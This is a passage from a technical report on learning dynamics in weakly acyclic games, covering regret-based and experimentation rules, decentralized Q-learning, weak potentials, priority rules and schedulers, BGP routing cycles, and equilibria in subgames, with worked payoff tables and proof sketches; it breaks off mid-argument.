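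Young's general proof has the same form as the one above. As Bokrantz summarises it, if sampling is sufficiently incomplete, there are a number of periods *M* and a probability p > 0 such that play from any state settles on a convention within *M* periods with probability at least p. So the chance of having settled after *rM* periods is at least 1 − (1 − p)^r. The guarantee holds for games that are weakly acyclic in Young's sense, which includes arrows between equally good replies. Young also showed that if players sometimes make mistakes, society occasionally switches from one convention to another, and that as mistakes become rarer, only some conventions keep a positive share of the time.

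Players can also base their choices on regret. A player's regret for a strategy is how much higher their average payoff would have been had they played it, given the others' past choices. Hart and Mas-Colell proposed regret matching, a rule under which players switch to alternatives with probability proportional to their regret. In every finite game, the long-run frequencies of the strategy profiles then almost surely approach the set of correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play in which no player would gain by replacing one strategy with another wherever it occurs. Play itself need not settle. Talebi notes that in matching pennies, the frequencies over stretches of a few hundred periods can stay far from the equilibrium even though the long-run average converges.

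In 2007, Marden, Arslan and Shamma obtained a stronger result for a narrower class of games. Their regret-based rule gives less weight to old periods and adds inertia. Johnston and colleagues report that it converges almost surely to a pure equilibrium in weakly acyclic games without ties. If the players repeat a profile for long enough, recent play outweighs earlier play, and the strategies a player regrets not having used are exactly the better responses to that profile. Because of inertia, there is a positive probability that the players repeat a profile for that long and that only one of them then changes strategy.

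### Learning from one's own payoffs

*Learning in games by random sampling* (Friedman and Mezzetti, 2001) presents a rule in which each player has a status quo strategy, sometimes tries another at random, and makes it the new status quo if it gives a higher payoff. The rule leads to an equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game. Players never have to find a best response, and Dindoš and Mezzetti (2006) point out that they need not know what their opponents do either.

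A trial is reliable only if nobody else changes strategy during it. Otherwise, a player may adopt a bad strategy because of a payoff caused by somebody else's move. In 2009, Marden and colleagues dealt with this problem for players who all experiment independently and see only their own payoffs.

The easiest case is a game in which all players always receive the same payoff. Each player usually repeats the strategy that has given the highest payoff so far and, with a small probability ε, tries a random one. Eventually the players find a profile with the highest possible payoff, and each keeps their strategy in that profile as their default from then on. Players with different payoffs cannot use this rule, because a player's highest payoff may date from a time when the others were playing different strategies.

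For weakly acyclic games, each player therefore keeps a baseline strategy together with a baseline payoff. In each period, the player uses the baseline strategy with probability 1 − ε and a random one otherwise. Three cases follow:

- If an experiment pays more than the baseline payoff, the new strategy and its payoff become the baseline.
- If an experiment pays the same or less, the baseline does not change.
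- If the player did not experiment, the payoff just received becomes the baseline payoff, because the others may have changed what the strategy is worth.

When one player experiments alone, the comparison is correct, and the player adopts the strategy only if it is a better response. At an equilibrium, a lone experiment never raises the experimenter's payoff, so the baseline strategies do not change. Changing them takes at least two experiments, either in the same period or one after the other. For instance, player 1's experiment may lower player 2's payoff, and player 2's experiment in the next period may then look good compared with that lower payoff. When ε is small, such pairs are much rarer than single experiments, so play follows improvement paths far more easily than it leaves equilibria.

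Marden and colleagues proved that for any probability p < 1, if the experimentation rate ε is small enough, play in every sufficiently late period is at an equilibrium with probability at least p. With a constant ε, play cannot stay at an equilibrium forever. If ten players each experiment 1 per cent of the time, at least one of them experiments in about 10 per cent of periods. A third version of the rule handles payoffs with random noise, but according to Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, it has the players explore in synchronised phases.

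### When decisions change the situation

In a stochastic game, the players' decisions also affect a state that influences what happens next. Arslan and Yüksel's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The state records, with some chance of error, whether both players cooperated in the previous round. A policy fixes a decision for each state, so with two states and two decisions each player has four deterministic policies, making 16 combinations. A stochastic game is weakly acyclic if, from every combination, some sequence of best replies leads to an equilibrium, with one player at a time replacing a whole policy. The main examples are games in which all players have the same costs and weigh the future equally.

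Each player knows the state and their own decisions and costs, but may not know that other players exist. In Q-learning, a standard method for a single learner, a player estimates the long-run cost of each decision in each state, assuming good decisions afterwards. The estimates converge to the correct values if everyone else's policy is fixed. When all players learn at the same time, each player's correct values change as the others' policies change, and play can oscillate forever.

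Arslan and Yüksel divide time into phases. During a phase, all players keep their policies, apart from occasional experiments, so their estimates become accurate if the phase is long enough. At the end of the phase, a player whose policy is within a small tolerance of the best keeps it. Any other player keeps the old policy with probability λ and otherwise switches to a near-best one. This process approximates best responses with inertia.

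The convergence guarantees assume that some sequence of joint decisions can lead from any state to any other, and that the tolerance and the rate of experiments are small. For any ε > 0, if every phase is longer than some threshold, the policies form an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε in all late phases. If the phase lengths grow without limit, this probability tends to 1. If they grow fast enough, the policies almost surely settle on one equilibrium. The guarantees apply to the players' policies, but in each period the players still make some random decisions as experiments.

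The rule can get stuck in a best-response cycle, such as the one in matching pennies with X. A second version compares the current policy with one randomly chosen alternative, so it accepts any improvement. This version converges in games that are weakly acyclic under better responses, but it has to keep two sets of estimates.

Both versions require the players to start and end their phases together. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) drops this requirement and gives conditions under which play still reaches an equilibrium with high probability.

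### Noisy payoffs without common phases

The rule that Chasparis proposed in November 2025 requires neither phases nor exact payoffs. Each player has a probability for each strategy and usually draws from these probabilities, but with a small probability picks a strategy uniformly at random. The strategy just used then becomes more likely, by an amount that depends on its payoff. Each player also has an aspiration level, which is a slowly changing average of past payoffs. The strategy is reinforced in full if its payoff is above this level and much less if it is below, though always by at least a small constant times *h*.

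A player who tries a strategy by accident must repeat it many times by chance before it becomes a habit. This is much more likely if the strategy has a higher payoff than the old one. If the step size ε is small, the chance that a better response with payoff *u* becomes a habit is about exp(−η/(εu)), where η is a positive constant. For a change that lowers the payoff, the chance is about exp(−η/(εh)), which is far smaller when *h* is close to 0. Play can therefore follow an improvement path to an equilibrium much more easily than it can leave one.

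Chasparis's theorem requires positive payoffs and small bounded noise. A player who deviates alone from an equilibrium to a non-equilibrium profile must also always get a lower payoff. Under these conditions, as the random trials, the step size and *h* shrink towards 0, the long-run distribution of play concentrates on pure equilibria. This is convergence in the weak sense, so a particular run need not stay at one equilibrium.

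Which equilibrium play favours depends on how easily players can reach it. Chasparis's example is the stag hunt:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| **B** | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |

From (A, B), the column player can move to A and receive 5, or the row player can move to B and receive 4. In the formula above, the cost of a move is proportional to 1/u, so the costs of moving to (A, A) and (B, B) are proportional to 1/5 and 1/4. The rule favours (A, A), which is better for both players. An earlier version without aspiration levels favours (B, B), where a player loses less if the other deviates. Simulations with and without noise agreed with both predictions.

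### Where simultaneous moves reach further

The proofs for simultaneous play use only the chance that one player moves while the others wait. When several players move together, play can also reach profiles that no improvement path reaches. In the following three-player game, play can get from some profiles to the equilibrium only through such joint moves.

Players 1 and 2 each choose 0 or 1, and player 3 chooses A, B or C. Under A, players 1 and 2 each want to differ from the other. Under B, both want 0, and under C, both want 1. Player 3's preferences depend on what the other two do:

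| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3's ranking |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | A, then B, then C |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | B, then A, then C |
| (1, 1) | C, then A, then B |

The only pure equilibrium is (1, 1, C). Suppose play starts at (0, 0, A) and the players improve one at a time:

| Profile | Who can improve | Where play goes |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, A) | player 1 or player 2, by choosing 1 | (1, 0, A) or (0, 1, A) |
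| (1, 0, A) | player 3, by choosing B | (1, 0, B) |
| (0, 1, A) | player 3, by choosing B | (0, 1, B) |
| (1, 0, B) | player 1, by choosing 0 | (0, 0, B) |
| (0, 1, B) | player 2, by choosing 0 | (0, 0, B) |
| (0, 0, B) | player 3, by choosing A | (0, 0, A) |

These six profiles form a trap, so the game is not weakly acyclic. Player 3 never has a reason to choose C, because players 1 and 2 never both play 1.

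Suppose players move simultaneously with inertia. At (0, 0, A), players 1 and 2 each want to differ from the other, so both may switch, which takes play to (1, 1, A). Player 3 then wants to switch to C. If player 3 does so while players 1 and 2 wait, play reaches (1, 1, C) and stays there.

Every profile in the trap leads back to (0, 0, A), and single improvements lead from each of the other five non-equilibrium profiles to (1, 1, C). Best responses with inertia therefore reach the equilibrium with probability 1 from any starting point. From (0, 0, A), this takes about 66 periods on average if each player who wants to move does so with probability 1/2.

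Weak acyclicity is therefore sufficient for such rules to converge but not necessary. Arslan and Yüksel made this point earlier with a larger three-player game, and noted that their Q-learning theorems also hold for games in which only simultaneous moves lead to an equilibrium. Yongacoglu and colleagues include simultaneous moves in their definition of weak acyclicity, so their weakly acyclic games are exactly those in which better responses with inertia are sure to converge. This report's definition allows only one player to move at a time, so it covers only some of those games.

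With two players, simultaneous best responses cannot help in this way. If such a game is not weakly acyclic under best response, its best-response graph has a trap. Every profile in the trap results from a best response, after which only the opponent may want to move, so the players never move together and play cannot leave. This holds even with ties, as long as players who already have a best response stay put. With three players, two may want to move after the third has made a best response, as players 1 and 2 do at (0, 0, A).

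The argument depends on best responses. A player who makes a better response that is not the best one may want to move again, at the same time as the opponent. The following two-player game has no ties, and its only pure equilibrium is (4, d):

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **2** | 3, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 3 |
| **3** | 4, 2 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 1 |
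| **4** | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

The cells (1, a), (1, b), (1, c), (2, a), (3, a), (3, b) and (3, c) form a trap that better responses by one player at a time never leave. But at (1, a), the row player gains by moving to 2 and the column player gains by moving to b. If both do so at once, play goes to (2, b), which is outside the trap. From there the column player can gain by moving to d, and the row player by moving to 4, which brings play to the equilibrium.

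## 1999–2026: Families of games proved weakly acyclic

Random improvement settles at an equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game, so it helps to know which games have this property. Checking directly requires finding an improvement path to an equilibrium from every profile, which is rarely practical in a large game. A potential makes this search unnecessary for acyclic games, and weakly acyclic games have a similar tool.

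### Weak potentials and priority rules

A weak potential is a number P(s) for each profile *s* such that at least one improvement move raises it from every profile that is not an equilibrium. Other improvement moves may lower it. A priority rule permits some improvement moves and forbids the rest, but always leaves at least one permitted move where the game has any. Milchtaich, who builds on a 2004 result by the mathematician Nikolai Kukushkin, shows that three statements about a finite game are equivalent:

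- The game is weakly acyclic.
- The game has a weak potential.
- The game has an acyclic priority rule, meaning that no path of permitted moves returns to its start.

In a weakly acyclic game, let P(s) be minus the number of moves on a shortest improvement path from *s* to an equilibrium. If *s* is not an equilibrium, the first move on that path leads one step closer to an equilibrium, so P rises by 1. P is therefore a weak potential.

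A weak potential P gives an acyclic priority rule that permits exactly the moves that raise P. Every profile that is not an equilibrium has such a move, and no path of these moves can return to its start because P rises at each step.

Under an acyclic priority rule, a path of permitted moves from any profile never repeats a profile, so it must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium. The game is therefore weakly acyclic. The same proof works for the best-response graph.

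In matching pennies with the extra strategy X, minus the distance to the equilibrium (X, X) gives these values of P:

| | H | T | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| **T** | −4 | −5 | −1 |
| **X** | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The game has 13 improvement moves, and eight of them raise P. If a rule forbids the other five, including the row player's switch from H to T at (H, T), every path ends at (X, X).

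Finding these values requires already knowing the paths, as with Monderer and Shapley's general recipe for potentials. To prove that a family of games is weakly acyclic, one has to find a weak potential or a priority rule in the games' shared structure. A priority rule can restrict which player moves, which strategies the mover may choose, or both.

### Strategies that are never a best response

Some strategies are not a best response to anything the others might do. After players delete them, further strategies may have the same defect in the smaller game. If repeated deletion leaves only equilibria, the original game is weakly acyclic under best response, as Kukushkin proved in 2012 and Apt and Simon proved independently of the number of players. Apt and Simon give this example:

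| | L (left) | C (centre) | R (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T (top)** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **M (middle)** | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **B (bottom)** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Row B is never a best response. Once row B is removed, column C is never a best response either. Row M and then column R drop out the same way, leaving only the equilibrium (T, L). The game still has an improvement cycle, from (B, L) to (B, C), (M, C), (M, L) and back to (B, L).

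Milchtaich's proof of the theorem uses a weak potential. Let the height of a strategy be the number of deletion rounds it survives, and let the height of a profile be the average height of its strategies. Here rows T, M and B have heights 4, 2 and 0, and columns L, C and R have heights 4, 1 and 3. The profile (B, L) therefore has height 2. If the column player moves to C, a best response, the height falls to 0.5, but if the row player moves to T, also a best response, it rises to 4.

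Some player can always raise the average height in this way. Take any profile that is not an equilibrium, and let *k* be the lowest height among its strategies. The next round deletes a strategy of height *k*, so that strategy is not a best response to the others, and the player using it can switch to one that is. Because all the others' strategies have survived *k* rounds, a best response to them has also survived, and the next round cannot delete it. The new strategy therefore has a greater height than the old one, and the average rises.

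Apt and Simon also showed that best-response play always reaches an equilibrium if the next mover is whoever has gone longest without playing a best response. The player who holds the first deleted strategy eventually gets a turn, drops it, and never returns to it. Play then stays in the smaller game, where the same argument applies to the next deletion. Their main example is the beauty contest, in which three or more players each pick a whole number from 1 to 100 and those closest to two thirds of the average share a prize. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 1.

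The result is weaker if players delete strategies that are only weakly dominated, meaning that some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. According to Kukushkin's *Best response adaptation under dominance solvability* (2007), every two-player game that this process solves has a best-response path from each profile to an equilibrium. With more players, the path may need a switch between two equally good responses, which does not raise the player's payoff.

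The three-player game with In and Out, which separated Young's definition from the current one, shows why. Out weakly dominates In for the third player, and once In is deleted, X is the best choice for each of the other two players whatever the other does. Deleting weakly dominated strategies therefore solves the game, even though better responses cannot leave the cycle under In.

A strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative is always better. Kukushkin shows a stronger result for games solved by deleting such strategies: players reach an equilibrium even if they all best-respond at the same time and without inertia, because after each round of play everyone's strategy has survived one more round of deletion.

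### Games of perfect information

In a game of perfect information, such as chess, players take turns and see all earlier moves. The game is a tree in which one player decides at each branching point and each end gives every player a payoff. A strategy specifies a decision for every point at which the player might have to choose, including points that play never reaches. Kukushkin proved in 2002 that all finite games of this kind, with any number of players, are weakly acyclic under best response.

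*Priority Rules, Potentials and Weak Potentials in Weakly Acyclic Games* (Milchtaich, 2017) uses a small game tree to show that even best responses can cycle in such games. Player 1 chooses L or R, and player 2 sees the choice and answers l or r. Player 2's plan "rl" means r after L and l after R.

| | ll | lr | rl | rr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **R** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

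The only pure equilibrium is (R, rr), but best responses can go from (L, rl) to (R, rl), (R, lr), (L, lr) and back to (L, rl).

The problem starts at (R, rl), where player 2 gains by answering R with r. Switching to lr makes this change, but it also changes the answer to L from r to l, which has no effect while player 1 plays R. Player 1 then gains by returning to L, for a payoff of 3. If player 2 had changed only the answer to R, play would have reached the equilibrium (R, rr).

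Kukushkin's priority rule lets a player change decisions only at points that the new course of play passes through. The rule never stops a player from improving, because decisions elsewhere do not affect the payoff from the move.

Le Roux and Pauly (2016), in *A Semi-Potential for Finite and Infinite Sequential Games*, prove that this rule is acyclic using a sum of payoffs for each player. For each option a player leaves unchosen at one of their decision points, the sum includes the payoff they would get if they chose it and everyone then followed their plans.

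- When someone else moves, the player's total stays the same. The options a player passes up all lie off the new course of play, and the mover may not change anything there.
- When the player moves, the payoff they now receive leaves the total and the payoff they received before joins it. The total therefore falls by exactly the player's gain.

No total can fall forever, so play must stop. The negative of the sum of all players' totals is a weak potential for the game. Along the cycle above, its values are −4, −3, −6 and −5. The switch to lr lowers it from −3 to −6, while the switch to rr would have raised it to −2.

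Le Roux and Pauly also prove that play stops after at most (*h* − 1)(*l* − 1) moves if the tree has *l* ends and no player distinguishes more than *h* levels of payoff. For the small tree, the bound is nine moves, but the longest permitted path has four.

Other players' moves do not affect a player's total, so a player with consistent preferences eventually stops moving even if the others move erratically, as long as they also follow the rule. However, from some starting points the rule prevents players from reaching equilibria that ordinary improvement paths can reach, and players who move at the same time can still cycle.

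Milchtaich uses a slightly stricter rule, which permits a change of strategy only if every partial version of it would give the player a lower payoff than the full change. This rule is acyclic. If there were a cycle, some decision would change during it while no decision further down the tree did. Each time that decision changed, the player making it would have to gain in the part of the game that starts there, because otherwise the player could have left out that change at no loss. Nothing else in that part changes, so the player's payoff there would keep rising and the decision could never return to its first value.

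If every player has only one decision point, a player can improve only by changing a decision on the course of play, so all improvement moves satisfy the rule. Such games are therefore acyclic, as Kukushkin had already proved in 1999.

### Strategic complementarities

Many games have what economists call strategic complementarity. Players choose a level of something, such as a price or an amount of effort, and if a player gains by moving from one level to a higher one, the same move is still a gain when the others choose higher levels. In 2005 Kukushkin, Takahashi and Yamamori proved that finite games of this kind are weakly acyclic, whatever the number of players.

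When each strategy is a single level, an improvement path to an equilibrium has two stages:

1. As long as some player gains by choosing a higher level, one such player does so. Levels only rise, so this stage ends, and nobody then gains by going up.
2. As long as some player gains by choosing a lower level, one such player moves to a best response. Levels only fall, so this stage ends too.

Nobody wants to go up again during the second stage. A player who has just moved is at a best response. If going up became attractive to a player after others had gone down, it would already have been attractive when the others' levels were higher. So at the end of the second stage, nobody gains by moving in either direction. With *n* players and *k* levels, each stage takes at most *n*(*k* − 1) moves. A slightly longer version of the argument uses only best responses.

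The following game has three levels for each player:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **3** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 1 |

The only equilibrium is (2, 2), but improving moves can cycle from (1, 1) through (2, 1), (2, 3), (3, 3), (3, 2) and (1, 2) back to (1, 1). The two-stage path follows the same route as far as (3, 3), where neither player gains by moving up. The column player then moves down to 2, and the row player moves to the best response, 2, instead of 1, reaching the equilibrium.

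When these games have two players and no ties, best responses cannot cycle, because every two-player game without ties that is weakly acyclic under best response is also acyclic under best response. With three players, best responses can cycle. For example, suppose three players in a ring each choose 0 or 1 and want to match the player before them. Best responses can go from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1) and back to (1, 0, 0). At each of these profiles, two players want to move, and one of the two moves leads directly to an equilibrium.

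*Better response dynamics and Nash equilibrium in discontinuous games* (Kukushkin, 2017) extends the theory to some infinite games, in which finitely many improvements can bring play close to the set of equilibria.

### Internet routing

The Internet consists of thousands of separately run networks. Each chooses which neighbour should carry its traffic to a given destination, and learns its neighbours' routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Computer scientists model this as a game in which each network is a player, its strategy is the next stop for its traffic, and its payoff depends on the whole resulting route.

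Fabrikant and colleagues describe three nodes that send traffic to a destination *d*. Each can send it directly or through a neighbour, and they rank the possible routes as follows:

| Node | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1–3–2–*d* | 1–*d* | 1–3–*d* |
| **2** | 2–1–3–*d* | 2–*d* | 2–1–*d* |
| **3** | 3–2–1–*d* | 3–*d* | 3–2–*d* |

All other routes are as bad as having no route. Node 1 therefore does better through node 3 only if node 3 uses node 2 and node 2 goes directly. But node 3 does better through node 2 only if node 2 uses node 1, so these conditions cannot both hold. The same is true of the other nodes, so the only equilibrium is for all three to go directly.

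Best responses can still cycle. The profiles below list the next stops of nodes 1, 2 and 3:

| Profile | Move that continues the cycle | Other node that could move |
|---|---|---|
| (*d*, 1, 2) | node 2 to *d* | none |
| (*d*, *d*, 2) | node 1 to 3 | node 3, to equilibrium |
| (3, *d*, 2) | node 3 to *d* | none |
| (3, *d*, *d*) | node 2 to 1 | node 1, to equilibrium |
| (3, 1, *d*) | node 1 to *d* | none |
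| (*d*, 1, *d*) | node 3 to 2 | node 2, to equilibrium |

A temporary fault can start the cycle. If the link between node 2 and *d* fails, node 2 sends its traffic through node 1, and node 3 then gets its favourite route, through nodes 2 and 1. When the link comes back, the nodes are at the first profile in the table.

From any profile outside the cycle, a node without a route can improve by taking its direct route, and play then reaches the cycle or the equilibrium. Every profile therefore has a best-response path to the equilibrium. If a fair coin decides which node moves whenever two can improve, play completes a full round of the cycle with probability 1/8. Without randomness, play can cycle forever, even though each node moves twice in every round.

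Whether a routing game is weakly acyclic depends on the preferences. Suppose that node 1 instead likes 1–3–*d* best and 1–*d* second, that nodes 2 and 3 have the corresponding preferences for 2–1–*d* and 3–2–*d*, and that all other routes are useless. Each node then wants to route through its neighbour exactly when that neighbour goes directly to *d*, so the game has no equilibrium, like Milchtaich's game with players of weight 1, 2 and 3. Apt and Simon note that some natural classes of routing games are weakly acyclic.

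Network engineers would prefer a stronger guarantee called safety, under which routes settle whatever the timing of the updates. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (2015) builds on earlier work to show that BGP is not safe on any network with more than one stable set of routes. For example, if two nodes each prefer to go through the other, there are two stable outcomes, in each of which one node gets its preference and the other goes directly. But if both start with direct routes and always update at the same time, they switch to each other, lose their routes, switch back and repeat forever. Having only one stable outcome does not guarantee safety either, since the three-node network has only one and is not safe. *Dynamics on Games* (2019) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for convergence when each node's preferences depend only on the next stop.

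### Who moves next

The routing cycle stops if the nodes move in a suitable order. Apt and Simon call a rule that picks the next mover a scheduler. The player it picks must be able to improve but may choose any better response, or any best response in a narrower version. A game respects a scheduler if every path that the scheduler allows ends at an equilibrium. Apt and Simon distinguish four types by the information on which the choice depends:

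- A local scheduler uses a fixed priority list and picks the first player on it who can improve.
- A set-based scheduler looks only at which players can improve.
- A state-based scheduler looks at the current profile.
- A general scheduler may use the whole history of play.

Any fixed priority list ends the routing cycle. For the cycle to continue, node 1 must have priority over node 3, node 2 over node 1, and node 3 over node 2, which no list allows. A set-based scheduler can make all three choices, because each involves a different pair of nodes, so it can keep the cycle going forever.

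A scheduler that sees the history of play can guarantee convergence only in games where a state-based scheduler, which sees only the current profile, also can. Start with the set of equilibria, and repeatedly add every profile at which some player can improve and all of that player's better responses lead into the set, until there are none left to add. If the set ends up containing every profile, a state-based scheduler can always pick the player who qualified the current profile, and each move leads to a profile added earlier until play reaches an equilibrium. If some profile is left out, every player who can improve there has a better response that stays outside the set, so play starting there can avoid the equilibria forever under any scheduler.

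After a best response in a two-player game, only the opponent may want to move. This leaves a scheduler little choice, so Apt and Simon conclude that a two-player game respects a scheduler exactly when it is acyclic under best response. Matching pennies with X and the small tree above both have best-response cycles, so neither respects a scheduler. In these games, a priority rule has to restrict the mover's choice of strategy instead. With three or more players, a game with best-response cycles may still respect a scheduler, as the routing game does.

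Apt and Simon sort finite weakly acyclic games into five nested classes for two players and find nine classes for more. The families fit into this scheme as follows:

| Family | Weakly acyclic for any number of players? | Is it enough to control who moves? |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by deleting strategies that are never a best response | yes | yes, but a fixed priority list may fail |
| Perfect information | yes | not always, even with two players |
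| Strategic complementarities, with single levels and no ties | yes | yes, if players whose best response is higher move first |
| Internet routing | depends on the preferences | any fixed list works for the three-node network |
| Congestion games with player-specific payoffs | yes | yes, any fixed list works with best responses |

The result for congestion games, which Apt and Simon credit to Brokkelkamp and de Vries, strengthens Milchtaich's theorem of 1996. A fixed list is also the simplest scheduler to write down. For ten drivers and five roads, it is a list of ten names, while a set-based scheduler needs a choice for each of 1,023 groups of drivers, and a state-based scheduler may need one for each of millions of profiles. Apt and Simon suspected that some games solved by deletion do not respect any set-based scheduler, even when players use best responses, but could not prove it.

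## 2002–2013: Pure equilibria in every subgame, and why three players differ from two

Every subgame of an acyclic game has a pure equilibrium, while a weakly acyclic game may have subgames without one. It is harder to tell whether a finite game must be weakly acyclic if every subgame has a pure equilibrium. If it must, we could prove weak acyclicity by looking only at equilibria, without tracing paths. Fabrikant and colleagues point out that in Internet routing, having a pure equilibrium in every subgame means that a stable set of routes exists whichever links fail, since a failed link deletes strategies.

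Yamamori and Takahashi (2002), in *The pure Nash equilibrium property and the quasi-acyclic condition*, proved that every two-player game with a pure equilibrium in every subgame is weakly acyclic, even under best response. They also found a game without ties, with three players and three strategies each, that has a pure equilibrium in every subgame but is not weakly acyclic under best response. Fabrikant and colleagues noticed that the same game is not weakly acyclic under better response either. In work published in 2010 and 2013, they determined for which sizes of game a pure equilibrium in every subgame guarantees weak acyclicity, and found a stronger condition that guarantees it for any number of players.

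### Two players

Suppose a two-player game is not weakly acyclic under best response. Then its best-response graph has a trap. Let *R* be the set of rows and *C* the set of columns that appear in the trap.

1. One player moving alone cannot complete a cycle, so the trap has at least two rows. For every row *r* in *R*, the trap therefore contains a move in which the row player switches to *r* as a best response.
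2. After that move, the row player has nothing to gain. The profile is not an equilibrium, so the column player can gain. No arrow leaves the trap, so it contains every profile in which the column player answers *r* with a best response.
3. By the same reasoning, for every column *c* in *C*, the trap contains every profile in which the row player answers *c* with a best response.

The subgame that keeps only the strategies in *R* and *C* has no equilibrium. If it had an equilibrium (r, c), no column in *C* would be better than *c* against *r*. Since *C* includes all the column player's best responses to *r* in the whole game, *c* would be one of them. In the same way, *r* would be a best response to *c* in the whole game. So (r, c) would be an equilibrium of the whole game, and by step 2 it would lie in the trap, which is impossible.

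If the row player has only two strategies, a single equilibrium is enough for weak acyclicity. A trap would use both rows, including the equilibrium's row. By step 2 it would contain every best response to that row, and so the equilibrium itself. With three rows this argument fails, because a trap may use only the other two. For example, in the 3×3 game where (T, L) gives each player 9, play can circle forever in the other two rows and columns.

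### What changes with a third player

With two players, the column player's best responses depend only on the row, so a trap that uses a row also contains the best responses to it. With three players, the third player's best responses depend on both other players' strategies, and a trap may use one strategy of player 1 and another of player 2 without ever combining them. Deleting all strategies that the trap does not use can then leave profiles outside the trap, and one of these may be an equilibrium.

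In the smallest example, from Fabrikant and colleagues, three players each choose 0 or 1. Everyone gets 2 at (0, 0, 0), which is an equilibrium, and 0 at (1, 1, 1). The other six profiles form a cycle:

| Profile | Payoffs | Only improving move |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2, 2, 1 | player 3 to 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1, 2, 2 | player 1 to 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2, 1, 2 | player 2 to 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2, 2, 1 | player 3 to 0 |
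| (0, 1, 0) | 1, 2, 2 | player 1 to 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2, 1, 2 | player 2 to 0 |

The last move leads back to (1, 0, 0). At three of these profiles, one player could move to (0, 0, 0), but that player already gets 2 and would gain nothing. Better responses therefore never leave the cycle.

Still, every subgame has an equilibrium. If all players can choose 0, the subgame contains the equilibrium (0, 0, 0). If player 1 has only strategy 1 and the others have both of theirs, (1, 0, 1) is an equilibrium, because only player 1 would gain by moving, and player 1 cannot move. Likewise, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are equilibria when player 2 or player 3, respectively, has only strategy 1. If just one player has a choice, that player's favourite profile is an equilibrium.

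### Without ties, the equilibrium keeps traps at a distance

The trap above depends on indifference at the profiles next to the equilibrium. In a game without ties, if a profile differs from an equilibrium in only one player's strategy, that player gains by switching to the equilibrium strategy, so there is an arrow from the profile to the equilibrium. Every profile in a trap must therefore differ from every equilibrium in at least two players' strategies.

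In a 2×2×2 game, only four profiles differ from a given equilibrium in at least two strategies: the opposite corner and the three profiles next to it. Those three differ from one another in two strategies, so single moves connect them only through the corner. A cycle among the four would have to follow the same line both ways, which is impossible because each line has an arrow in only one direction. Every 2×2×2 game without ties that has an equilibrium is therefore weakly acyclic under best response, whether or not its subgames have equilibria.

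For larger games, Fabrikant and colleagues use a second fact: a trap of the best-response graph cannot lie inside a subgame that is itself weakly acyclic under best response. From any profile of such a trap, a best-response path of the subgame would lead to one of the subgame's equilibria. Play stays in the trap as long as each move is also a best response in the whole game. If a mover has a better option in the whole game, that option must be a deleted strategy, so the trap extends outside the subgame. If play reaches the subgame's equilibrium, some player must still want to move, because the trap contains no equilibrium of the whole game. Only a deleted strategy can offer that player a gain, so the trap again extends outside the subgame.

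Now suppose player 3 has *M* strategies, the other two players have two each, there are no ties, and every subgame has an equilibrium. Call the equilibrium of the whole game (0, 0, 0), and suppose there is a trap. Among the profiles where player 3 plays 0, only (1, 1, 0) is two changes away from the equilibrium. Moves by players 1 and 2 connect it only to profiles one change away from the equilibrium, which cannot be in the trap. Player 3 would therefore have to make both the move into (1, 1, 0) and the move out of it. But a player who has just made a best response gains nothing by moving again, so the trap cannot contain (1, 1, 0).

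The trap therefore never uses player 3's strategy 0, so it lies inside the 2×2×(M − 1) game without that strategy. If the result holds for M − 1, that smaller game is weakly acyclic under best response, which contradicts the second fact. Since the result holds for M = 2, it holds for every M by induction.

The result also holds for 2×3×M games. In these games, a trap can contain two profiles with player 3's strategy 0, so play can pass through them. Fabrikant and colleagues check each way this can happen and show that it leads either to a subgame without an equilibrium or to two different best responses where only one can exist.

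### A cycle inside a ring of low payoffs

Games of the remaining sizes are large enough to contain a trap. The simplest construction has four players arranged in a circle, who each choose 0 or 1.

1. *The equilibrium.* If everyone plays 1, everyone gets 4.
2. *The cycle.* Player 1 starts as the only one playing 1. Player 2 joins by switching to 1, then player 1 leaves by switching to 0. Player 3 joins, player 2 leaves, and so on around the circle. After eight moves, player 1 is alone again. At each profile on the cycle, the player whose turn it is to move gets 2 and the others get 3.
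3. *The ring.* At every other profile, each player gets the number of their own strategy, 0 or 1.

| Who plays 1 | Number of profiles | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| everyone | 1 | 4 each |
| one player | 4 | 2 for the next player in the circle, 3 for the others |
| two neighbours | 4 | 2 for the first of the two, 3 for the others |
| nobody, two opposite players, or three players | 7 | 0 for playing 0, 1 for playing 1 |

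On the cycle, the player whose turn it is gains 1 by moving, while anyone else who changes strategy falls from 3 to 2 or less. No improvement move leaves the cycle, so better-response play that enters it never gets out. The equilibrium gives higher payoffs than any profile on the cycle, but it is at least two strategy changes away, and the first player to move toward it would land in the ring.

To check the subgames, suppose first that all four players can play 1. The subgame then contains the equilibrium of the whole game. If some player can play only 0, the subgame lacks part of the cycle, since every player plays 1 somewhere on it. There are two cases:

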